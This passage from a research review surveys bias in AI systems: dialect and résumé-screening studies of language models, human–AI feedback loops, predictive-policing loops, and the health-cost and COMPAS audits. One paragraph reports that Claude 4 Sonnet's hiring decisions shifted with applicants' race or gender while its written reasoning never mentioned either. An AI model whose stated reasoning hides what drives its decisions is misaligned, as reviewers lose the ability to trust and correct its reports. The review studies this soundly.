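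Later tests found that dialect bias persists, but they complicate the idea that models reliably hide their bias once the subject comes up. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the difference grew when they saw both versions together, much as Bai and colleagues had found with pairs of candidates. Naming the dialect made the bias even worse. *Aligning to What?* (2025) also reports negative views when researchers named the group openly.

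Kondapally's models rated the tweets rather than their authors, and some of the traits, such as sophistication, partly describe a style of writing. A low rating for an informal tweet is less serious than a low opinion of its author. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) extended the dialect comparison to 19 models and 16 text-labeling tasks, and found that models reproduced racial stereotypes.

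### The dispute over résumés

Researchers who test models with résumés have found different results even on which group the models favor. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan studied three embedding models, which turn résumés and job descriptions into vectors and rank applicants by how closely the two match. The models preferred white-associated and male names. They favored female names in only 11.1 percent of cases, according to Keita and colleagues. A year later, An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, call those differences mild, at 1 to 2 percent.

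Gao and colleagues gave 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, the same test, based on a large field experiment with American employers. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points, with older models first within each family. A plus sign means the model favored white or male names, and a minus sign means it favored Black or female names.

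| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (could be chance) | −0.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

None of the 13 models released after 2023 favored white names by more than chance could explain. Nine of the 13 race gaps were smaller than one point, so "near zero" describes most of the models better than "reversal", the term Gao and colleagues use. Their comparison also relies on a single earlier model, and most of the commercial models they tested were their makers' cheaper versions.

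Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps in the same direction. In simple tests, a short instruction against discrimination had kept bias close to zero. They kept the instruction but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When these commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favored Black over white applicants and women over men.

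A person reading the models' reasoning would not have noticed the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned either.

Keita and colleagues asked models about pay and found a less reassuring result for women. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions each, for two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary in the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3 percent. Differences by race were less consistent. The male versions also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. On a subset of 300 résumés with identical wording, a male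 name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role. Part of the pay gap therefore comes from how applicants describe themselves.

### What could reverse the direction

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' test, it invited women slightly more often than men. In Keita and colleagues' test, its salary estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The studies used different résumés and cues, so they are only loosely comparable, but a model can evidently favor women at one step of hiring and men at another. A company that checked only invitations for bias would miss the difference in salary estimates.

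Results also depend on how the model is asked. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no reliable effect of names in hiring, lending or medical triage, compared two ways of asking. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that the choice between rating people and ranking them affected the results about as much as the demographic signals did. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment on hiring emails in which models favored white over Hispanic applicants, but acceptance rates varied across 820 wordings of the request.

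The type of model may explain why Wilson and Caliskan's results point the other way. An embedding model gives no answers for human raters to approve or reject, so it may keep more of what it learned from its training text. Post-training seems to change how models treat groups. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* covers 77 models. Nearly all of those with only pre-training favored "we" over "they", but only some of those with post-training did.

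Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected for the bias in the training text and later came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test the same model before and after post-training. The explanation also fits some models better than others, since GLM-5.1, from April 2026, had one of the larger gaps.

The lean toward Black and female applicants could also be a response to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks removed phrases about diversity from Meta's description, and the gap stayed about the same. But all their prompts still contained a warning against discrimination, which may have made the models overcorrect. The warning cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found a smaller lean in the same direction without such a warning.

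### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. Language models often represent an idea such as a person's gender as a direction in the space of their internal states, which are long lists of numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ only in race or gender, and average its internal states for each group in every layer.
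2. Subtract one average from the other, scale the result and shorten it to length 1. This gives a direction **u** along which the groups differ.
3. Find the point *b* on this direction that lies halfway between the two groups.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, shift each internal state **v** to that halfway point:

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

If texts about Black applicants average 4 along the race direction and texts about white applicants average 2, the halfway point is 3. The edit changes one résumé's value from 4.2 to 3 and another's from 1.9 to 3, so later calculations can no longer use this number to distinguish the two. It leaves the rest of the internal state unchanged.

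In four models with public weights, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but listed an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. An employer who only deletes names would leave such clues in place. The edit lowered two models' scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point, but it lowered Gemma-3 12B's score by 3.7 points.

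Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this edit, so an employer who rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They did not test for bias by age or disability, and a developer would need to find other directions to correct for those.

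### Whether models are more biased than people

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five works to support their claim that models typically exaggerate the bias of the people who produced their training data. Judging by their titles, one is about image generators, one is about judgments from faces, and two are about reasoning and moral choices rather than social groups. For racial bias in language models, the main evidence for the claim comes from Hofmann and colleagues, who found covert stereotypes more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people.

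The comparison is uneven because people in the human studies openly chose adjectives for a named racial group, while the models responded to a dialect without any mention of race. People who hide their prejudice in a survey might also judge the author of a tweet harshly. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models openly about African Americans, most of the models were more positive than people had been in any of the human studies. A fair test of covert bias would give people the same tweets and questions as the models. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with human ones.

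Résumé tests allow a closer comparison between models and people. In the field experiment that Gao and colleagues copied, employers contacted white-named applicants 1.6 points more often than Black-named ones at the same firm. GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names somewhat more than the employers did, while the later models in the same test did not favor them. The gaps of up to 12 points in Karvonen and Marks's test are much larger than the employers' gap, but they favor Black-named applicants. They support the claim that models can be more biased than people, but not the claim that models exaggerate the prejudice they learned from people.

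Abramski and colleagues compared people and three models on the same word-association task. Both responded to about 12,000 cue words, 100 times per word, and the researchers measured how strongly the resulting networks linked social groups with traits and emotions. The models resembled people on some biases and differed on others. The best support for the claim that models are more biased than people is the hiring game with invented groups, where both also faced the same task and the models sorted the groups into separate jobs more than people did. Models therefore show more bias than people in some tasks, but nobody has shown that they do so in general.

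### Whether bias grows with each generation

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also write that many biases increase with each new generation of models, but much of the evidence they cite is about model size. Bai and colleagues found that larger models had stronger biases in the word task, but found no such pattern in the decisions. Hofmann and colleagues compared small and large versions of the same models, trained on the same text, and found that the large ones had more covert prejudice and less open prejudice. New models are often larger than old ones, but they also differ in their data and post-training, so a trend with size does not establish that bias increases over time. Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor and found no significant change in covert bias.

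The hiring game is more direct evidence for the claim, since newer models did worse at it. Gao and colleagues' results are evidence against it. The race gap in OpenAI's models shrank from 2.12 points to 0.61 and then 0.14, regardless of which group was favored, and the gender gap in the Claude Haiku line fell from 5.80 points to 0.41. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 study that found less racial and gender bias in recent models when résumés explicitly stated the applicant's race and gender. Developers may be fixing the biases that researchers test for most often. If so, résumé gaps would keep shrinking while dialect bias and the tendency to typecast new groups stayed the same or grew.

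Nobody can properly check this for the leading models, because developers do not publish comparable results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the standardized data needed to track fairness over time does not exist. Almost all the developers of seven leading models reported scores for mathematics, science and coding, but most results for safety and responsibility tests, including BBQ, were missing. Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal tests, and that a fairness measure suited to hiring may not suit medical diagnosis.

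More reporting of BBQ scores would help only a little, because GPT-4 did almost perfectly on BBQ's open-ended questions and still gave stereotyped answers in Bai and colleagues' indirect tests. To see whether covert bias is growing, researchers would need to run the same indirect tests on every new model and keep the old models available for comparison.

### From a test to an applicant

Matched pairs measure how a model responds to prompts that a researcher wrote. Karvonen and Marks changed the gap by about ten points by adding a few paragraphs about a company to the prompt, so estimating the gap at a real employer requires that employer's prompt, model and rules for using the model's answers, which outsiders rarely have. Workday, which is fighting a class action over its screening software, counts virtually all Fortune 500 companies as customers, according to Gao and colleagues, but no one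 can work out from a customer list how many applicants a language model rejected.

A matched-pair gap can at best help estimate harm per use, not total harm. If different employers use models that lean in opposite directions, the average gap could be close to zero even though many people lost an interview because of their name. A model's advice to invite an applicant also doesn't determine who gets the job, because a recruiter may follow or overrule it.

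## Experiments with people who use biased AI

Many employers rely on recruiters to catch the mistakes of screening software. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review. Experiments suggest that human review is a weak safeguard when candidates are about equally good, because people then tend to choose whomever the system recommends. It works better when people can see that the advice is wrong. However, some field experiments in hiring have found AI fairer than the recruiters it replaced.

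### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés online for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. In each round, a participant saw five male candidates and had four minutes to pick three for an interview. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged these four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often white candidates made up the majority of the picks.

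Participants did the first round without advice. In the later rounds, a simulated AI recommended candidates either evenly, with a moderate bias or with a severe one. The moderate bias copied the rates at which three real embedding models had favored white applicants, or reversed those rates. The severe version recommended candidates of only one race. These are the results for the better-paid jobs, as the percentage of cases that favored white candidates:

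| Type of advice | AI recommendations | People's choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 |
| Even | 50 | 49 |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74 | 75 |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26 | 25 |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100 | 90 |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0 | 9 |

People matched the moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. When the bias was extreme, they still followed it about 90 percent of the time, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues' description of participants pushing back overstates what happened. Even the remaining 10 percent may not be resistance, because when the AI always favors one group, any slip or random choice can only lower the match.

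Participants who said the AI's advice was unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Their choices hardly changed when a severe bias favored white candidates for well-paid jobs and other candidates for badly paid ones, but shifted by about 49 percentage points when the bias was reversed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognize a familiar stereotype more easily than an unfamiliar one. Many recent models slightly favor Black applicants when they screen résumés, and a recruiter watching for old-fashioned prejudice might not notice this.

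The design made it easy to follow the AI. The four serious candidates were equally qualified, so participants could let the AI decide without risking a worse choice. Recruiters who can see that one candidate is better, and who have to work with the person they hire, may follow it less. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get because of privacy concerns.

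### Bias that people learn from a system

The hiring experiment measured choices that people made while they could see the AI's advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a system's bias also changes the judgments people make before they see its answer.

The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets. A new group of 50 people did the task alone and showed no bias overall. This group then did 300 more trials in which they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change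 their mind. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51 percent of the time in the first 50 of these trials and 61 percent of the time in the last 50. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and its judgments did not change.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with 3 percent flipped to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percent. When they gave it random labels, 53 percent of them "sad", it called every set sad, because with nothing else to learn from, its best guess was always the more common label.

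People also learned from an accurate system. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised participants' average overestimate only from 0.6 to 2.7 points, although the overestimate reached 5.0 points in a longer follow-up. Relative to each person's starting level, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. This suggests that AI advice can improve or worsen people's judgment, depending on its quality.

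Only one of the main experiments dealt with social groups. Participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. When they chose again right afterward, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32 to 38 percent, while it fell slightly in a control group that saw abstract patterns. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

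### Errors that outlast the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people kept making an AI's mistakes after it was taken away. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant that the patient was ill, and for the other half, the reverse. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most pictures but was always wrong about those in which 40 percent of the cells were dark.

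In the second of three experiments, people with the AI's help misdiagnosed 35 percent of these pictures, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the AI was removed, the first group still misdiagnosed 18 percent, compared with 5 percent for the other group. The first group also tended to make the same error on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, the error rate of people who started with the AI barely fell after it was removed, from 37 to 33 percent. Practicing alone first did not protect people either, as their error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent once they began receiving the AI's advice.

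These participants still rejected the wrong advice about two times in three, far more often than those in the hiring experiment. This is probably because they could rely on a visible rule, whereas Wilson's participants had four equally good résumés. Professionals sometimes rely on AI too little. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) cites studies in which people gave AI predictions too little weight in radiology and fact-checking, and others in which judges often overrode risk scores.

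Vicente and Matute's experiments show that people can pick up a systematic error within minutes, but not that they would pick up a prejudice. The disease was fictitious, no patient suffered, and the second phase followed directly after the first. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a follow-up, offers some evidence from real clinics. It describes a case study in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The follow-up also found that a warning about AI error reduces the effect.

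### Field experiments in hiring

Laboratory studies of biased advice use systems that researchers have made biased, so these studies cannot show whether real systems make hiring worse. To find out, researchers have to compare a working system with the recruiters it would replace.

Jabarian and Henkel ran an experiment with 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. A human recruiter then reviewed every interview and decided whether to make an offer. Applicants who spoke to the AI received offers 9.73 percent of the time, compared with 8.70 percent for those who spoke to a person, and were 17 percent more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would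 produce worse results. In a survey, 3.3 percent of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent in the human group. A later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the extra hires did not lower productivity.

The experiment is good evidence that an AI interviewer can help applicants, but weaker evidence about fairness. Offers can rise overall without reducing unjustified differences between groups, and applicants may overlook discrimination or perceive it where there was none. The AI only asked the questions, so the experiment did not test biased recommendations. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

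Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested an AI that judged applicants itself. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and had professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool independently score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool gave women and applicants from underrepresented racial minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, higher scores than the recruiters did. On shortlists based on the tool's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates was over 7 points higher.

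A more diverse shortlist could come from a bias in the other direction, so it matters whether the scores were accurate. Avery and colleagues looked up applicants' careers a year later and found that the tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day and depended too much on the answer to the first question. Career outcomes are an imperfect check because they partly reflect the decisions of other employers, who may be prejudiced. But if those employers favored white men, that should have made the tool look worse.

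Requiring applicants to record their answers without an interviewer present cut the share who continued with their application by 45 percentage points, compared with 17 points for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded version, so an employer who adopted the whole package would lose women at this stage and gain them at the next.

*Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a similar result from résumé screening. In a 2022 field study by Pisanelli, a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with recruiters who read the applications themselves. Together, these studies contradict the view that using AI in hiring generally makes it less fair. They are also consistent with Wilson and colleagues' findings, because a recruiter who follows advice closely will follow it whether the system is good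 or bad.

### How a feedback loop works

In hiring, the loop that Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe would run as follows:

1. A screening system gives applicants from one group lower scores than they deserve.
2. A recruiter follows the scores and hires few of them.
3. The company's records show few successful employees from that group, because it has no performance data on people it never hired.
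4. The developer trains the next version on those records, and it scores the group low again.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest analysis of such a loop. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police find crime only where they go, so each decision affects the data for the next one.

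Suppose that two districts have the same amount of crime but that, by chance, the police have recorded six crimes in district A and four in district B. Each day the department sends its only patrol to one district, chosen at random in proportion to the records. District A therefore has a 60 percent chance at first. The patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and each crime it finds adds one to that district's count.

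The next record will come from A with probability 0.6, which would raise A's share of all records to 7/11, or 64 percent. Otherwise it comes from B, and A's share falls to 6/11, or 55 percent. On average, A's share stays where it was:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

Nothing in the data moves the share back toward the correct 50 percent. After 1,000 more records, A will have 606 on average and B 404. The gap will have grown from two crimes to about 200, and it will look like solid evidence that A is more dangerous.

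Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the long run, A's share settles at a random value instead of correcting itself to one half, even though the two districts are the same. That value is drawn from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts of six and four. Its average is 0.6 and its standard deviation is about 0.15. A has roughly a one in four chance of ending up below one half, in which case B becomes the supposed trouble spot.

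In this version the gap in recorded crimes grows, but A's expected share of them does not. The share does grow if the department always sends the patrol to the district with more records, because A then gets every patrol from the first day and B's count stays at four. It also grows if one district has slightly more crime. Ensign and colleagues show that if a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 52 percent.

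They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of drug use from public health data. The busier area should have received 57 percent of the patrols, but the model sent it nearly all of them.

### When the loop weakens

To correct the records for how often the police patrol each district, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each record with a probability equal to the district's share of patrols. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but A gets 90 percent of the patrols. Of every 100 crimes the patrols find, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. The department would drop 90 percent of A's records and 10 percent of B's, leaving about 9 from each, so the data would correctly show equal crime. It could also keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts. In the Oakland simulation, the correction brought the patrols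 close to the right split. It changes only the data that go into the software, so a department could use it without access to the program's code.

Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. With the 10 and 11 percent crime rates, if reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the second district 53.6 percent of patrols in the long run instead of all of them, very close to the correct 52.4 percent. The remaining error is larger when crime rates differ more, unless one district has nearly all the crime.

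Both remedies assume that reports and patrol discoveries reflect the true crime rate, an assumption Ensign and colleagues call crucial. But some neighborhoods report less of their crime than others, and officers may watch one group more closely than another on the same street. Correcting for the number of patrols would not remove these biases. The analysis also shows what this kind of software would do under stated rules, not what happened in any city that used it.

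### Which links have evidence

Experiments have shown that biased AI output changes human decisions, at least in the short term. Glickman and Sharot also showed that a network trained on slightly biased human answers can become more biased than the people who gave them. They did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first, so they tested the steps of the feedback loop but not the whole loop. Ensign and colleagues studied the whole loop in policing, but only with mathematics and simulation.

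For language models, the complete loop is an inference. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite the hiring experiment to show that biased AI affects people's decisions, but they cite no study showing that those decisions return to the training data. Members of Wilson's team write more cautiously in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that such loops "can also exist" in hiring and policing.

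The inference is stronger for screening software that a company retrains on its own past hires, where all four steps are in place, than for a general chatbot. A chatbot learns mostly from public text, and most hiring decisions are presumably missing from its training data for the same reason researchers can't see them, which is that they are private. Its bias could return to the training data more easily through the text and pictures it produces, which people publish and developers later collect.

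It is less certain that bias would then grow with each generation of models. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the network exaggerated the bias in people's answers because those answers were noisy. When it learned from consistent labels with a small bias, it copied the bias without enlarging it. Models usually answer more consistently than people, so a new model that learned from an older one's answers might reproduce its bias at about the same strength.

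## Audits of scoring systems in health care and criminal courts

An auditor who obtains hospital or court records can check whether a system's predictions about people came true, which a matched-pair test cannot show because its applicants are invented. The records show who received which score, what the institution did with it and what happened to the person afterward. Such audits have found large racial differences in scores that affect medical care and bail. In health care, a badly chosen proxy caused the differences, and replacing it with a better one removed most of the bias. In the courts, researchers still disagree about whether the differences amount to bias, and judges have often departed from the scores.

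### A health program that predicted costs

The clearest audit is of the health care software that Mullainathan compared with his résumé experiment. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this commercial software, which American health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that programs of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

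The researchers compared patients with the same score, using the insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so in effect they had to be sicker to get the same help. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure.

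The gap arose in four steps:

1. The program takes in a patient's insurance claims for one year, without the patient's race.
2. It predicts what the patient's care will cost in the next year, as a proxy for how much care the patient will need.
3. Black patients cost less than white patients who are just as ill. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged $1,801 a year.
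4. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient.

All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transportation, work and child care, and to Black patients' dealings with doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

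Two obvious checks would not have revealed the bias. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the program predicted costs about equally well for both. Black patients also did not look underrepresented, since they made up 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold and 11.9 percent of all the records. The program still passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

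### Changing the target

The researchers measured the gap with a simulation that replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients near the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The higher figure is a benchmark set with hindsight, because the swaps relied on illnesses the patients turned out to have, which no program could have known in full beforehand.

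A program with a new target would achieve less than that. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three programs of their own on the hospital's data in the same way and changed only the outcome to predict. These are the results for the patients each program placed in the top 3 percent:

| Target | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
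| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients selected for extra care. The group selected this way accounted for less of the hospital's spending, but whether that is a drawback depends on the purpose of the care. An insurer that only wants to find its most expensive patients has a reason to predict total cost, and could argue that its task justifies the racial difference. This defense is weak because extra care works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, not by reducing costs overall. The program that predicted avoidable costs was better at finding patients headed for such crises than the one that predicted total cost, and it also selected more Black patients.

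Human review was a weak safeguard in this hospital, as it was in the hiring experiments, because doctors did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the difference. If the hospital had chosen the people with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9 percent.

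### After the health audit

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this work in a future version of the product. The researchers also offered other organizations free help removing bias, according to NIHCM, the health care foundation that funded the study.

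Eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Their silence matters because companies, nonprofit hospitals and government agencies used similar programs that predicted costs, and one manufacturer's repair of its own program did not fix the others.

The problem became well known. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, from 2022, tells people who assess hospital readmission models to ask whether the predicted outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Such programs also stayed in use. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, from 2023, an organization that pays for health care says it uses algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", including to choose patients for care management. Neither source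 shows how many programs still use cost as a measure of illness.

### The COMPAS dispute

A similar audit of a program used in criminal courts led to a much longer argument. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above 4 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It gives these results:

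| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the program had rated as higher risk. For Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, nearly twice the white rate. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the program had rated as low risk, and it was much higher for white defendants. Both differences favored white defendants. Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above,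 a stricter cutoff than the 4 that some critics thought was too low.

Northpointe replied with a different measure, the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again. It was about the same for Black and white defendants, so a judge could read a high score the same way for either group. Other critics tested calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and found that COMPAS met this standard too.

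The data set also contained too many people who had reoffended, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent and changes the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an equation connects their measures:

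FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate.
- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends.
- PPV is the positive predictive value.
- FNR is the false negative rate.

The equation comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a program with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 flags 65 percent of the 500 people who will reoffend, or 325. Those 325 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it flags about 542 people, 217 of them wrongly. That is 43 percent of the 500 who will not reoffend.

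In a group with a base rate of 0.4, the same program flags 260 of the 400 people who will reoffend. It flags about 433 people in all. The other 173 are flagged wrongly, and they make up 29 percent of the 600 who will not reoffend. The PPV and the FNR are the same in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are one and a half times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

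In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Because these rates differed, a high rating could not mean the same thing for both groups without some difference in error rates. A developer can remove that difference only by letting the PPVs differ or by missing more people who reoffend. In the example, cutting the first group's false positive rate to 29 percent without missing more people who reoffend would raise its PPV to 0.69. Flagged people from that group would then be more likely to reoffend, on average, than flagged people from the other, and a judge who treated them alike would be ignoring a real difference in risk. Chouldechova calculated that removing the difference in Broward County while keeping the PPVs equal would mean rating about 70 percent of Black defendants who reoffend as low risk, up from 28 percent.

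Any useful score faces the conflict unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Judges face it too, because the equation applies whenever a program or a person divides people into high and low risk.

Which measure should take priority depends on how the score is used. Suppose a court added a year to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk rating. Chouldechova shows that the average penalty for people who would not reoffend would then differ between groups by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about 2.6 months more for Black defendants than for white defendants. Differences in age, sex, criminal record and current charge explain only part of this gap. Adjusting for them lowers the odds of a false higher-risk rating for Black defendants from 2.6 times those for white defendants to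 1.72 times. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and a false positive there may do no harm.

### Crimes that never lead to an arrest

All the COMPAS figures use arrests as a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Many of the people recorded as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught.

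Arrest records bias a comparison of groups when the police catch reoffenders in one group at a higher rate than in the other. Suppose half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 40 and 30 percent, and a program that learns from these records will reproduce the difference. An audit that uses the same records will find the program's predictions accurate, just as the health program looked fair when judged by costs.

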